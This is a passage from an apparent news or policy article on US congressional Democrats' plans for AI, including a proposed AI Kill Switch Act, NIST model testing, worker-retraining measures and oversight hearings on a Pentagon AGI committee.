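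Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House ban, wants her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Other members have narrower plans. Ted Lieu of California is promoting an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a process for testing models. He has also proposed a fund for retraining workers, paid for with revenue connected with the depreciation of data centers. Rounds wants a commission on how Congress can support workers as AI changes the job market. The retraining fund and the commission come closer than anything in the enacted law to preparing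 the economy for AGI, although both would be just as useful if AI displaced only some clerical workers.

From January, Democratic chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature, so the open hearings with AI executives that Casar requested in August will no longer depend on a Republican speaker. The Pentagon's AGI committee will be an early test of how much the new majorities want to know. Its report is due less than a month after they take over, and the armed services committees can ask the deputy secretary under oath how often the AGI committee met.
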